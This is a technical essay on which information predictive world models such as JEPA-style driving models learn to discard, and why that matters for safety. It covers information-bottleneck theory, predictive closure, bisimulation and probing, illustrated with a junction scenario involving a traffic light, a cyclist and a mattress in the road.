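# What predictive world models learn to ignore and why it matters for safety

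## What a predictive world model is and what it means for one to ignore something

A world model is a learned model that represents the state of an environment and predicts how that state will change, often given an action. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that living things carry working models of the physical world in their minds, which let them try out an action mentally before taking it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea from Craik to current robotics and video generation and finds no consensus on what the term covers. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika, the computer scientist Yann LeCun describes a world model as one that takes an estimate of the world's current state and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state.

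A machine with such a model can plan by comparing the predicted results of several actions before it takes any of them. In a car, for example, a world model uses past sensor readings to anticipate how traffic will develop and predicts the outcome of a proposed manoeuvre (*JEPAhead*, 2026). But a camera delivers far more information than any model can carry forward, so the model must discard some of it, and a good average forecast does not guarantee that the loss was harmless. It is hard to find out whether the model has discarded information that safety depends on, partly because "the model ignored it" can mean at least three different things.

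### The parts of a world model, at a junction

In a driving example, the car under the system's control, called the ego vehicle, approaches a junction with a traffic light. A cyclist waits at the kerb for the light to change, and clouds move overhead. The light and the cyclist come from *Predictive Closure*, in which Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) use them to ask what a world model will keep.

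The encoder is the network that turns each camera image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small research model of this design, trained on simulated tasks such as pushing a block into place. Its encoder turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 colour values, into 192 numbers.

A second network, the predictor, takes the latent state and an action, such as gentle braking, and predicts the next latent state. Feeding each prediction back into the predictor extends the forecast by another step, though errors accumulate as the forecast gets longer.

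The planner then searches for the actions with the best predicted outcome. In LeWorldModel, the encoder turns a picture of the goal into a latent state. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences, the predictor forecasts the result of each, and the planner scores each sequence by the squared distance between its final latent state and the goal's. It then draws new sequences close to those with the lowest scores and repeats the process. The machine carries out only the first few actions of the best sequence before planning again from a new image. A car would need a score that also covers what happens along the way, because a path that hits the cyclist can still end on the far side of the junction.

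The planner in this design receives only the latent state and the predictor's forecasts from it, never the camera image. If the encoder maps a scene with a red light and the same scene with a green light to the same latent state, even a very good planner has no basis for acting differently in the two. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) surveys dozens of driving systems that use latent representations as the interface to planning, so this dependence is not limited to toy models.

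### Reconstruction and latent prediction

Nobody specifies what the 192 numbers should stand for. Training settles that, and there are two main ways to train.

Under reconstruction, another network rebuilds the observation, usually its pixels, from the latent state, and training penalises any difference from the original. This pushes the latent state to encode whatever fills the image, including clouds. It can still omit small but important details, because errors in them add little to the penalty. A distant traffic light ten pixels across, for example, covers only about 0.2% of a 224-by-224 image.

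Latent prediction does away with the rebuilding. The model forecasts its own encoding of the next observation, an arrangement with the name joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Writing $f$ for the encoder, $g$ for the predictor, $x_t$ for the observation at time $t$ and $a_t$ for the action, the quantity that training makes small is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\| g(f(x_t), a_t) - f(x_{t+1}) \|^2 + \lambda\, R(f(x_t)).$$

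The first term is the squared error between the predicted and actual next latent state, averaged over pairs of consecutive observations. The second is a regulariser, $R$, weighted by $\lambda$.

In the first term, the encoder produces both what the predictor works from and the target it has to match. Training can therefore lower the error by making the forecasts better or by making the targets easier, and the easiest target is one that never changes. If the encoder gives every image the same 192 numbers, the predictor only has to repeat them and the error is exactly zero. This failure is called collapse, and it leaves the model unable to tell a junction from a car park.

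The regulariser is meant to prevent this by forcing latent states to spread out. LeWorldModel's version pushes them toward a Gaussian distribution, a multi-dimensional bell curve, with equal spread in every direction. Checking that shape directly in 192 dimensions is hard, so training projects a batch of latent states onto 1,024 random directions, measures how far each one-dimensional projection departs from a bell curve, and averages the results. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) lists other ways to prevent the same problem, including penalties on variance and covariance, and a slowly updated copy of the encoder that supplies the targets.

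All of these require the latent state to vary, but none specifies what it should vary with. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) points out that most methods constrain global statistics of the latent states, and that a model can satisfy those constraints while losing particular information. At the junction, road layout and the positions of other cars might account for the variation in all 192 numbers, leaving no room for the colour of the light. Information theory can partly explain which features are kept, based on how well each one predicts its own future and that of the others.

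### The case for discarding detail

The developers of latent prediction regard the loss of detail as its main attraction. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), the position paper that gave the approach its name, argues that nobody can predict every pixel of every future frame of a video. The texture of a carpet, leaves moving in the wind and ripples on a pond are either impossible to forecast accurately for any length of time or take enormous resources to forecast. A model that has to reproduce them uses its capacity on a task it will fail at anyway.

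Forecasting a range of outcomes instead of a single one works for text, LeCun says in the conversation with Manyika, because the number of possible next words is finite and a model can attach a probability to each. But he says no one knows how to write down a useful distribution over all possible video frames. He therefore favors a representation that leaves out the unpredictable part. He compares this to scientific practice, citing the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without the position and velocity of every molecule. Meta (2023), announcing the image model I-JEPA, the first model built on this plan, added that models trained to fill in every missing detail make mistakes no person would make, such as hands with extra fingers, because they concentrate on irrelevant details. *Equilibrium World Models* (2026), a work in economics, makes the same argument about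 forecasts of whole populations, where reproducing every cell of next period's distribution would use capacity on detail that no decision depends on.

This is right for the clouds over the junction, which are hard to predict and don't affect what the car should do. But the argument tends to conflate being irrelevant with being hard to predict. LeCun writes of details that are "irrelevant or hard-to-predict", and the clouds are both. The loss above, however, rewards predictability and has no term for relevance. The next change of a traffic light is hard to predict from a camera image, yet it matters a great deal to what the car should do.

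LeCun says that the training criteria should minimise the information discarded, but the amount of information is a poor guide to its importance. The colour of a three-colour traffic light matters more to a driver than the clouds do, yet it carries less than two bits of information, far less than the clouds.

LeCun's position paper proposes three ways to address the worry that a car's world model will ignore traffic lights. The first is to stack models, so that a coarse one forecasts roughly when the car will arrive without tracking lights, pedestrians and other traffic, while a fine one below it handles the next few seconds. The predictor can also take an extra input that represents what is still unknown, such as which branch of a fork the car ahead will choose. Finally, LeCun grants that the design of the networks determines only implicitly what the model represents, and suggests adding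 outputs that engineers train to predict quantities they already know to be relevant. The two-term loss of LeWorldModel includes neither the extra input nor the extra outputs.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* takes a middle position. It agrees that exact pixels should not be the goal, but treats reconstruction quality as a good way to trace what a compressed state has lost. It argues that only testing can settle how much reconstruction matters.

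### The information at issue

A feature is relevant if it changes which action is best or how much harm an action does. Predictive training may lead a model to ignore three kinds of relevant information, each for a different reason.

Because the loss is averaged over all training images, rare hazards usually have little effect on it. Suppose a mattress lies in the road beyond the junction, and only one training image in 100,000 shows anything like it. Unless the errors on that image are unusually large, it contributes about a hundred-thousandth of the loss. Zeng and Dong note that safety-critical events are sparse even in large driving logs. These events also come in many kinds, each rare but together common enough to matter, which engineers call the long tail.

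Signals of intent are small and brief. When a cyclist looks over one shoulder or sets a foot on the pedal, a few pixels change for half a second. Those changes can help predict where the cyclist will be two seconds later, though not reliably.

In chaotic dynamics, tiny differences in the present grow into large differences later, so detailed forecasts fail beyond a certain range. Clouds are an example. A driving system can ignore them, but for a service that warns of hailstorms, they are the main thing to predict correctly. Relevance depends on the task, so a model trained without one has no information about which details are relevant.

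### Dropped, mis-forecast, unused

Now suppose the light changes, the cyclist pulls out, and the car drives on without braking. At least three different faults could have produced what an observer on the pavement sees.

The encoder may have dropped the information, so that the colour of the light or the foot on the pedal never entered the latent state. Or the latent state may have held all of it, but the predictor wrongly carried the cyclist forward as a stationary object. Or the predictor may have correctly put the cyclist in the car's path, but the planner didn't use that forecast. This last fault is easy to build by accident. A squared distance adds up the gaps across all 192 numbers, and the cyclist may affect only a few of them, so a plan that ends in a collision can score almost as well as one that doesn't. Singh (2026) argues in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* that a planner's scoring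 rule can throw away information that the encoder has represented perfectly well.

Improving the predictor or the planner won't make up for a dropped feature unless the information reaches them by another route. If the model retains a feature but doesn't use it, changing only the scoring rule may be enough.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, formalize part of this. They count a world model as faithful if it meets two conditions. Different states of the environment must get different latent states, and forecasting from a latent state must give the same result as letting the environment advance and then encoding it. Dropping violates the first condition, and mis-forecasting violates the second. They warn that a bad latent forecast can come from the encoder, the predictor, or both. At the junction, for example, if the encoder drops the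 light, the predictor loses its best clue to what the cyclist will do next. Their standard is stricter than safety requires, since the car would have to keep information about the clouds. The car only needs different latent states for situations that call for different actions.

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for finding out why a planner ranks plans badly. The tester resets a simulator to exactly the same starting moment before running each candidate plan, encodes what actually happened, and gives the planner those latent states instead of the forecasts. If the planner now ranks the plans well, the forecasts were at fault; otherwise, the problem is in the latent state or the scoring rule. The test can't be run at a real junction, because the same moment can't be restored there.

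### What a probe can show

Telling a dropped feature from an unused one requires a different tool, called a probe. A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained on frozen latent states to test whether a feature can be read from them. For the traffic light, researchers would run the encoder on many labelled images, save the latent states, train the probe to output "red" or "green" from them, and test it on images not used in training. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the 192 numbers.

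A probe's success is good evidence that the information is in the latent state, with some provisos that *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews. A powerful probe can memorise its training examples, so researchers also train it on scrambled labels and compare the two scores. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with the feature. If cross traffic always moves when the light is red, a probe for colour can succeed on a latent state that encodes only the traffic. The remedy is to test the probe on scenes where the traffic doesn't match the light. A probe's success also doesn't show that the planner uses the feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, notes that a network can contain leftover information that no later computation uses.

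A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls failure poor evidence of absence, because another probe might have succeeded. Linear probes in particular can miss information that a network stores non-linearly, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses. To conclude that an encoder dropped the light's colour, we would want several probes to fail, including non-linear ones, and a similar classifier to succeed on the raw images, showing that the images contained the colour.

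Accuracy can be misleading when a hazard is rare. If debris appears in one image in a thousand, a probe that always outputs "no debris" is right 99.9% of the time. The useful figures are the fraction of debris images the probe detects and how often it raises a false alarm.

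## What information theory predicts will be dropped

The loss in latent prediction has no term for relevance, so whether the encoder keeps the colour of a traffic light depends on how much it improves the forecast. Information theory measures, in bits, both a feature's contribution to the forecast and the space needed to store it. Comparing the two gives a first idea of what a model with limited capacity will drop.

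### Entropy, mutual information and prediction

The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value before anyone observes it. If $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A light that is red half the time and green the other half has an entropy of 1 bit, while one stuck on green has an entropy of zero because looking at it gives no new information.

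Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X),$$

where $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. If the light keeps its colour from one moment to the next nine times out of ten, seeing it now cuts the uncertainty about its next colour from 1 bit to 0.47, so the two colours share 0.53 bits. If every colour is a fresh coin toss, they share nothing.

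Bialek and Tishby (1999), in *Predictive Information*, take $X$ to be the past of a data stream and $Y$ its future, and call the mutual information between them predictive information. They show that it is a small part of what an observer takes in. Write $S(T)$ for the entropy of a recording of length $T$. If the statistics of the process don't change over time, then a past and a future of length $T$ have entropy $S(T)$ each and $S(2T)$ together, which gives

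$$I_{\text{pred}}(T) = 2S(T) - S(2T).$$

Most of the entropy of a long recording grows in proportion to its length, because every minute adds new randomness, and that part cancels in the subtraction. The remainder grows more slowly than the recording, so the share of the information that is useful for prediction shrinks toward zero. In principle, a model can discard nearly everything in a long recording and still forecast as well as before. This supports LeCun's case for discarding detail, but it doesn't establish whether the light would be among the details discarded.

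### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, turned the idea into a rule for compression. With $X$ as the past, $Y$ as the future and $Z$ as the latent state, the best encoder is the one that minimises

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y).$$

The first term is the number of bits the latent state stores about the past. The second is the number of bits it provides about the future, and $\beta$ sets the most bits worth storing to gain one bit about the future. At $\beta = 0$ the best encoder maps every observation to the same point, and as $\beta$ grows the encoding becomes arbitrarily detailed.

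The 1999 paper allows $Y$ to be any variable of interest. For a recording of speech, $Y$ could be the words or the speaker's identity, and the best encoding depends on which is chosen. Creutzig and colleagues later made $Y$ the future, an approach that *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reviews under the name past-future information bottleneck. The forecasting horizon also matters, and *Characterizing information loss in a chaotic double pendulum with the Information Bottleneck* (2022) traces a separate trade-off for each one.

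In theory, a model drops any feature that doesn't help it predict the future. Suppose the past consists of two independent parts, $A$ and $B$, and only $A$ carries information about the future $Y$. A latent state that keeps both parts stores $H(A) + H(B)$ bits and provides $I(A;Y)$ bits of information about $Y$. Removing $B$ saves $H(B)$ bits without making the forecast worse, so it improves the objective by $H(B)$ for any value of $\beta$. The theory therefore predicts that a model will ignore flickering leaves. Consistent with this, the latent-prediction models in *VJEPA* (2026) filtered out high-variance distractors in a noisy test environment.

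A feature that does predict something is kept only if it supplies enough information about the future for the bits it takes to store. *On Predictive Information in RNNs* (2019) explains that, by a theorem called the data processing inequality, a state computed from the past can't hold more information about the future than it holds about the past. Each stored bit therefore supplies at most one bit about the future. If $\beta$ is below 1, nothing is worth storing, and above 1 a self-contained feature is kept if it supplies more than $1/\beta$ bits about the future per bit stored.

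Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best encoder:

$$p(z\mid x) \propto p(z)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid z)\,]\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it compares the distribution of futures that could follow the observation $x$ with the distribution predicted from the latent state $z$. Two observations with the same distribution of futures get the same encoding, however different they look. For example, a junction gets the same encoding whether its light is red or green if whatever the encoder has to forecast is equally likely to follow either.

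All of this describes an ideal. LeWorldModel's loss has no mutual information term; a list of 192 numbers and a regulariser limit its capacity instead. Researchers also dispute whether ordinary deep networks behave like bottlenecks. *Neural spikes as rare events* (2023) notes that Saxe and colleagues (2019) found that earlier results suggesting they do were specific to the set-up used. The bottleneck still helps distinguish information that an efficient forecaster would have to drop from information that is dropped for other reasons. Information about rare hazards mostly falls into the second group.

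### Rare hazards are cheap to store

Rare and unpredictable are different properties, so in the bottleneck's terms, the rarity of mattresses in the road is not a reason for a model trained to predict to drop one.

Suppose a mattress appears in 1 frame out of 10,000. Its presence or absence has an entropy of

$$-0.0001\log_2 0.0001 - 0.9999\log_2 0.9999 \approx 0.0015 \text{ bits}.$$

That is very little information, but storing the feature takes no more than that. If seeing the mattress in one frame determines whether it will be in the next, the 0.0015 stored bits provide 0.0015 bits of information about the next frame, which is the most any feature can provide per stored bit.

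Real hazards come and go, so say that each one stays in view for 30 frames on average. The stored bits then supply about 0.0014 bits about the next frame, or 94% of their cost. Compare a common feature that is present half the time and also lasts 30 frames on average at each turn. It costs 1 bit and supplies 0.79. If $\beta$ gradually falls and the encoder has to economise, the common feature goes first. (A hazard that flashed up for a single frame at random would supply almost nothing and would go at once, but the reason would be its unpredictability.)

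Squared error gives a very different result. If a model drops a feature and always outputs the feature's average, its mean squared error is the feature's variance, which is $p(1-p)$ for a feature present with probability $p$. This is about 0.0001 for the mattress and 0.25 for a fair coin, so dropping the coin adds about 2,500 times as much error. Squared error also doesn't account for how easy a feature is to store. If a network has room for one more number, it can use that room for either feature, and storing the coin removes far more error.

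Errors in reconstructed pixels add up over an object's area, and a mattress is bigger than a traffic light. But even a mattress that filled the picture would be only about 500 times as large as a distant light ten pixels across. For a similar change in brightness, the light would still dominate the loss.

Latent prediction is harder to judge, because the encoder sets the scale of its own outputs. *Joint‑Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares the two ways of training. It writes reconstruction as a squared error on the original sample. Its latent objective requires the latent coordinates to be uncorrelated and each to have unit size. The encoder can make a rare feature meet that condition by scaling it up. For example, a coordinate that equals $-0.01$ on ordinary frames and 100 on frames with a mattress has an average of zero and a variance of one.

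But a coordinate like that is far from Gaussian, so a regulariser like LeWorldModel's would penalise it heavily. The mattress would have to share a coordinate with something else, for example by occupying the top ten-thousandth of that coordinate's bell curve, which starts 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. The theory allows this arrangement but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

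Limited training data make hazards even more likely to be dropped. The bottleneck method assumes the joint distribution of past and future is known, and Tishby and colleagues set aside in a footnote the problem of sampling it well enough. If a hazard appears in 1 frame of 10,000 and each encounter lasts 30 frames, a million frames (about nine hours of video at 30 frames a second) contain only three or four encounters on average. If encounters occur independently, a hundred thousand frames have a 72% chance of containing none. Frames within an encounter are nearly identical, so three encounters show a network only three mattresses, each under different light. The network may well encode those three and still miss the next one.

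This also explains why the long tail is hard even for a model that gives each rare feature appropriate weight. A ladder, a mattress and an escaped horse look very different. Unless the encoder groups them into one category, such as objects the car can't drive over, it has to learn each from its own few examples.

The number of bits also doesn't depend on how much harm an object can cause. Suppose every mattress in the recordings were replaced by a sheet of newspaper that appeared just as often and stayed just as long. The entropy and the predictive information would be the same, even though hitting a mattress can do great harm and driving over newspaper does none. Tishby and colleagues point out that Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, deliberately left out the value of a message to its recipient. Their remedy was the variable $Y$, but if $Y$ is the future, the method captures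 value only to the extent that it happens to coincide with predictability.

### Predictive closure

Another important difference between the bottleneck and latent prediction is where the target comes from. In the bottleneck, someone fixes the target $Y$ in advance, so an encoder that ignores the cyclist leads to poor forecasts of the cyclist, which raise the loss. In a JEPA, the encoder also produces the target, so if it drops the cyclist, the target omits the cyclist too and the loss doesn't penalize the omission.

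Levy and colleagues work out which features such a system will keep. Write $F_t(S)$ for the joint values of a set of features $S$ at time $t$. Their theorem states that an ideally trained encoder represents the set that solves

$$\max_{S\ \text{feasible}} I\big(F_t(S);\,F_{t+1}(S)\big).$$

A set is feasible if some encoder can represent it and its entropy equals that of the latent state. The selected set is the feasible one with the most information about its own future, which Levy and colleagues call the predictive closure.

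The proof has three steps. First, the regulariser gives the latent states of every encoder the same distribution, and therefore the same entropy, so encoders can differ only in their prediction error. Second, Levy and colleagues assume that the errors are Gaussian with the same variance $\sigma$ in each of the $k$ latent coordinates. The lowest achievable loss is then $k\sigma$, and the uncertainty left about the next latent state is $\tfrac{k}{2}\log(2\pi e\sigma)$ plus a constant. Lowering this loss therefore lowers the uncertainty, which raises the mutual information between successive latent states because the total entropy is fixed. Third, the latent state and the full set of features that can be read from it determine each other, so the result also holds for the features.

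They then split the uncertainty that remains into two parts. With $X_t$ as the whole current observation, the best set minimises

$$H\big(F_{t+1}(S)\mid X_t\big) + I\big(X_t;\,F_{t+1}(S)\mid F_t(S)\big).$$

The first part, aleatoric uncertainty, is what nobody could predict about the set's next values even from the complete image. The second, predictive leakage, is the information about those values that is in the image but not in the set. Adding a feature to the set increases the aleatoric uncertainty if the feature's next value is random, and reduces the leakage if the feature helps predict other members of the set.

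Suppose the latent state can hold two of four 1-bit features: the traffic light's colour, whether the cyclist is riding, and whether each of two clouds covers its own patch of sky. The light's colour is an independent fair coin toss at each step, and the cyclist rides at the next step if and only if the light is green now. Each cloud feature keeps its value from one step to the next about six times in seven, so its current value provides 0.4 bits of information about its future.

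| Pair in the latent state | Aleatoric uncertainty (bits) | Predictive leakage (bits) | Predictive information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and cyclist | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Both clouds | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Cyclist and one cloud | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Light and one cloud | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

The light's current colour doesn't predict its next colour, and the cyclist's current state doesn't predict the cyclist's next state. Both features therefore score zero and rank below the clouds when judged separately. But the light's current colour does predict the cyclist's next state, so the pair scores one bit and ranks above the clouds. Experiments by Levy and colleagues with small trained models found an effect in the same direction.

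This protection depends on how steady the clouds are and how often the light affects what happens next. If the clouds were slightly steadier, keeping their values 12 times in 13, they would supply 1.2 bits and displace both the light and the cyclist, even though nothing about the junction had changed. If the light governs visible movement in only one frame out of 20, its current colour contributes at most 0.05 bits to the forecasts of other features but takes up to 1 bit to store.

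Treating the light as a coin toss also exaggerates the danger for short forecasts. A real light that changes every 30 seconds on average is almost certain to be the same colour a tenth of a second later, so its current colour provides about 0.97 of the 1 bit of information in its next colour. The colour becomes close to random only when the forecast jumps far ahead. The length of the time step can therefore determine whether the light is a good feature or a bad one, as Levy and colleagues observe of slow features in general.

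When the predictor receives an action as well as the latent state, the same derivation favours features that the agent can influence, because the action helps predict them. An exogenous feature such as the light gets no such advantage unless it predicts something that the agent does influence. Driving models may have less reason to encode a red light if they receive braking as an action input. In recordings of human driving, a red light predicts that the ego vehicle will slow down, but a predictor that already receives the braking needs the light much less to forecast the vehicle's next position.

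The theorem's objective counts bits, so like the bottleneck it doesn't penalize the mattress for being rare. A 0.0015-bit feature needs room for only 0.0015 bits. But the link from squared error to bits relies on the bell-curve assumption, which doesn't fit errors about a rare object, since they are nearly always tiny and occasionally huge. Without that assumption, Levy and colleagues prove only that lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information, which is too weak to guarantee that training will keep a feature worth a thousandth of a bit.

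### Accounts that rank features one by one

Earlier theories mostly use a feature's own behaviour to predict whether it will be dropped. The best-known example is *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, 2024), which analyses how deep networks without nonlinearities learn during training. It compares latent prediction with a method that reconstructs missing parts of the input. In a simplified setting where both methods end up with similar representations, latent prediction is biased toward features with high regression coefficients. A feature's regression coefficient is how much the best linear forecast of the target changes when the feature changes by one unit, so noisy features have low coefficients.

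This measure doesn't penalize rare hazards either, because the coefficient is a covariance divided by a variance, and rarity shrinks both. For the mattress that stays in view for 30 frames, the coefficient from one frame to the next is about 0.97, compared with 0.93 for the common feature of the same duration. A loss penalizes rarity when it counts raw variance, as reconstruction loss does.

Ranking fails for the traffic light. If each feature predicts only itself, the two approaches agree. When all features have the same entropy, the best set consists of those with the most predictive information. When their entropies differ, choosing the set is a packing problem with fixed values and sizes. But once one feature predicts another, a feature's value depends on what else is in the set. The light is worth up to one bit if the set includes the cyclist and nothing otherwise. Levy and colleagues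 add that linear theories can't express some of these relationships, for example when the light determines which of two objects will change.

This makes the set-based account the better guide to a real junction, where almost everything that matters predicts something else. But it isn't reassuring, because it makes features harder to check. An engineer who follows Littwin and colleagues can check a feature by studying that feature alone, while one who uses the set-based account also has to know what else is in the scene, how much room the latent state has, and which other sets are competing for that room.

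### When prediction and reward disagree

Every criterion so far has rewarded some form of predictability. In *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, animajumdar writes that the main unresolved technical question about JEPAs in robotics is whether predictable features are the useful ones. The theory of state abstraction starts from usefulness instead. It studies when a decision-maker can safely treat two situations as one.

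Its strictest standard is bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to the same groups of equivalent states. A bisimulation metric turns this into a distance:

$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big( |r(s,a) - r(s',a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P(\cdot\mid s',a)\big) \Big).$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $P$ is the distribution of next states, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts the future. $W_d$ is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$ itself, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Two states can share a latent state without any loss to the planner if and only if the distance between them is zero.

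Value equivalence requires only that a model correctly predict the reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so the model may misrepresent futures in ways that don't affect that total. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, places world models on a spectrum from pixel reconstruction toward selective compression, with JEPAs in the middle and value-equivalent systems such as the game-playing program MuZero further along. Kim also states that two histories can have identical distributions of future observations and still call for different actions. A latent state that is sufficient for prediction can therefore be insufficient for control.

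Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, gives a minimal example. A patch in the corner of the image shows one of two values, redrawn at random at every step, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if its action matches the current value. The current value doesn't help predict future observations, so the bottleneck removes it and predictive closure doesn't require keeping it. Two states that differ only in the patch have a bisimulation distance of exactly 1, because for either action their rewards differ by 1 and their next-state distributions are the same, which makes the second term zero. Bisimulation therefore keeps the patch, whereas the latent-prediction models that Pendharkar trained without rewards lost it.

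A traffic light at a junction between tall buildings comes close to this. The buildings hide the cross traffic until it is too late to brake, and there is no cyclist at the kerb. The light's colour then has little to do with what the camera will record a moment from now, yet it determines whether driving on is safe. The criteria disagree the other way about an advertisement on the bus ahead. It looks the same from frame to frame, so storing it helps a predictive encoder, while bisimulation would merge a bus advertising shoes with a bus advertising holidays.

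Bisimulation has a second advantage for safety. The distance between a road with a mattress on it and a road without one depends on what happens in those two states, not on how often they occur. Unlike bits and squared errors, this distance doesn't shrink as the hazard becomes rarer.

Bisimulation has substantial drawbacks. Someone has to supply a reward that accounts for the harm. A network trained to match bisimulation distances also learns from sampled pairs of states, and if it draws them at random, only about 1 in 5,000 compares a frame with the mattress to one without. Engineers can counter this by sampling such pairs more often. A state that is ideal for one reward may also lack information that another task needs. Predictive training is appealing in large part because it needs no reward.

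One could also return to rate-distortion theory, the older theory that the bottleneck was meant to replace. The designer chooses a distortion function that measures how bad it is to represent $x$ by $z$, and the best encoding minimises the average distortion for a given number of bits. Tishby and colleagues object that the right function is rarely available, and that choosing one arbitrarily means selecting features arbitrarily. This objection is strong for speech, since nobody knows exactly which components of a sound the ear uses. It seems weaker for driving, where the extra harm from mistaking a mattress for clear road is at least roughly known. Squared error on pixels is also a choice of distortion function, and for driving it is a worse choice than one based on harm.

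### When latent prediction recovers everything

Latent prediction provably loses nothing in one setting. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies LeJEPA, a training recipe that pulls the encodings of related observations together and pushes the latent states toward a Gaussian distribution. LeWorldModel extends LeJEPA with actions and a predictor.

In the world of their theorem, $N$ independent variables $z$ each follow a bell curve and change according to

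$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between one moment and the next. The encoder never receives $z$. It receives observations that some unknown and possibly very nonlinear process has made from $z$, much as a camera turns positions and speeds into pixels. The theorem states that an encoder with $N$ outputs that minimises the loss recovers $z$ exactly, up to a rotation or reflection of the whole space.

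Any function of a Gaussian variable splits into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-degree parts, known as Hermite polynomials. If the variable's correlation between successive moments is $\rho$, the correlation of the degree-$d$ part is $\rho^d$. With $\rho = 0.9$, the quadratic part correlates at 0.81 and the cubic part at 0.73. Any curvature in the encoding therefore makes successive latent states less alike, so the encoder with the lowest loss is linear.

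Recovery up to a rotation means each latent number may blend several variables. *DSReg* (2026), a follow-up that aims to recover the variables individually, treats such recovery as the weaker form of identification. The blending is mostly harmless for the car, because a linear probe can undo it, and Klindt and colleagues prove that planning in the rotated space gives the same plans and costs, provided the planner's cost doesn't change under rotation.

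The theorem holds up very well in simulation. When the encoder's architecture matched the process that generated the data, Klindt and colleagues recovered up to 2,048 variables with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) above 0.999. So latent prediction does not inherently lose information, and what it loses depends on the world and on the representation's capacity.

But the theorem assumes that the latent state has one number for every variable and that all the variables fade at the same rate, so it doesn't cover cases where variables compete for space. When Klindt and colleagues gave the encoder fewer numbers than the eight variables of a test world, it kept as many variables as would fit and recovered the rest poorly. Their account leaves open which variables it keeps, but predictive closure offers an answer under its own assumptions.

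If variables change at different rates, an encoder can drop one even when it has room for all of them. Suppose one variable has $\rho = 0.99$ and another has $\rho = 0.9$. The square of the steadier variable has a correlation of about 0.98, which is higher than the other variable's maximum of 0.9. The square is also uncorrelated with the steadier variable itself. A regulariser that checks only variances and covariances would therefore let the encoder use two outputs for the steadier variable and its square, and leave the other variable out. A regulariser that enforces a full Gaussian distribution would penalise this, since the square of a Gaussian variable isn't Gaussian.

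The theorem doesn't cover rare hazards. Klindt and colleagues prove a converse, that among worlds with independent variables, unchanging statistics and additive noise, the Gaussian is the only distribution that guarantees linear recovery. A variable that is 0 in 9,999 frames and 1 in the next is far from Gaussian, and it doesn't fit the noise assumption either. Without the guarantee, the encoder might or might not keep the hazard, and experiments have to determine which. For a single continuous variable in this class of worlds, the most predictable function still preserves the order of its values, so a non-Gaussian variable might survive in a distorted form that a nonlinear probe could read.

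The guarantee is weak for rare events even in a nearly Gaussian world. Klindt and colleagues show that when training comes close to its optimum, the mean squared error of recovery stays below a bound that shrinks as training improves. But a low mean error still allows large errors on rare frames. Suppose an encoder is perfect except on 1 frame in 10,000, where its output is 3 standard deviations off. Its mean squared error is only 0.0009, but the frames it gets wrong could be the ones with the mattress.

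How the data were gathered also matters. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from the theorem's Gaussian process, $R^2$ reached 0.95. Recovery was much worse when the images came from episodes in which a trained controller moved the arm toward goals. With consecutive frames, a linear readout explained 71% of the variance of one joint's angle and essentially none of the other's. With frames eight apart, the best spacing, it explained about 80% of both. The arm and the rendering were the same throughout, but the goal-directed movement covered only a narrow part of the space and broke several of the theorem's assumptions at once.

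Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data by exploration that resembles a random walk. This is practical for a simulated arm but too dangerous for a car in traffic. Recordings of competent driving instead show careful, purposeful movement, in which drivers spend nearly all their time well away from the situations that a safety engineer would most like the encoder to represent.

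## Experiments on signals that matter but cannot be predicted

A signal can determine the best action and still be useless for predicting what the camera will record next. In 2026, two studies built such signals into artificial images and trained small models on them. The signal vanished from the latent state in one study but survived in the other because it had visible consequences there.

### A patch that determines the reward

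The two-valued corner patch in Pendharkar's experiment covers 3 by 3 pixels of a 12 by 12 greyscale image. The background is a pattern of stripes that shifts in a fixed way at every step, so a model can learn to predict it exactly.

The experiment independently varies whether the agent's action changes the patch and whether the patch determines which action earns the reward. A traffic light corresponds to a patch that is exogenous (the agent can't influence it) and relevant (it determines which action earns the reward).

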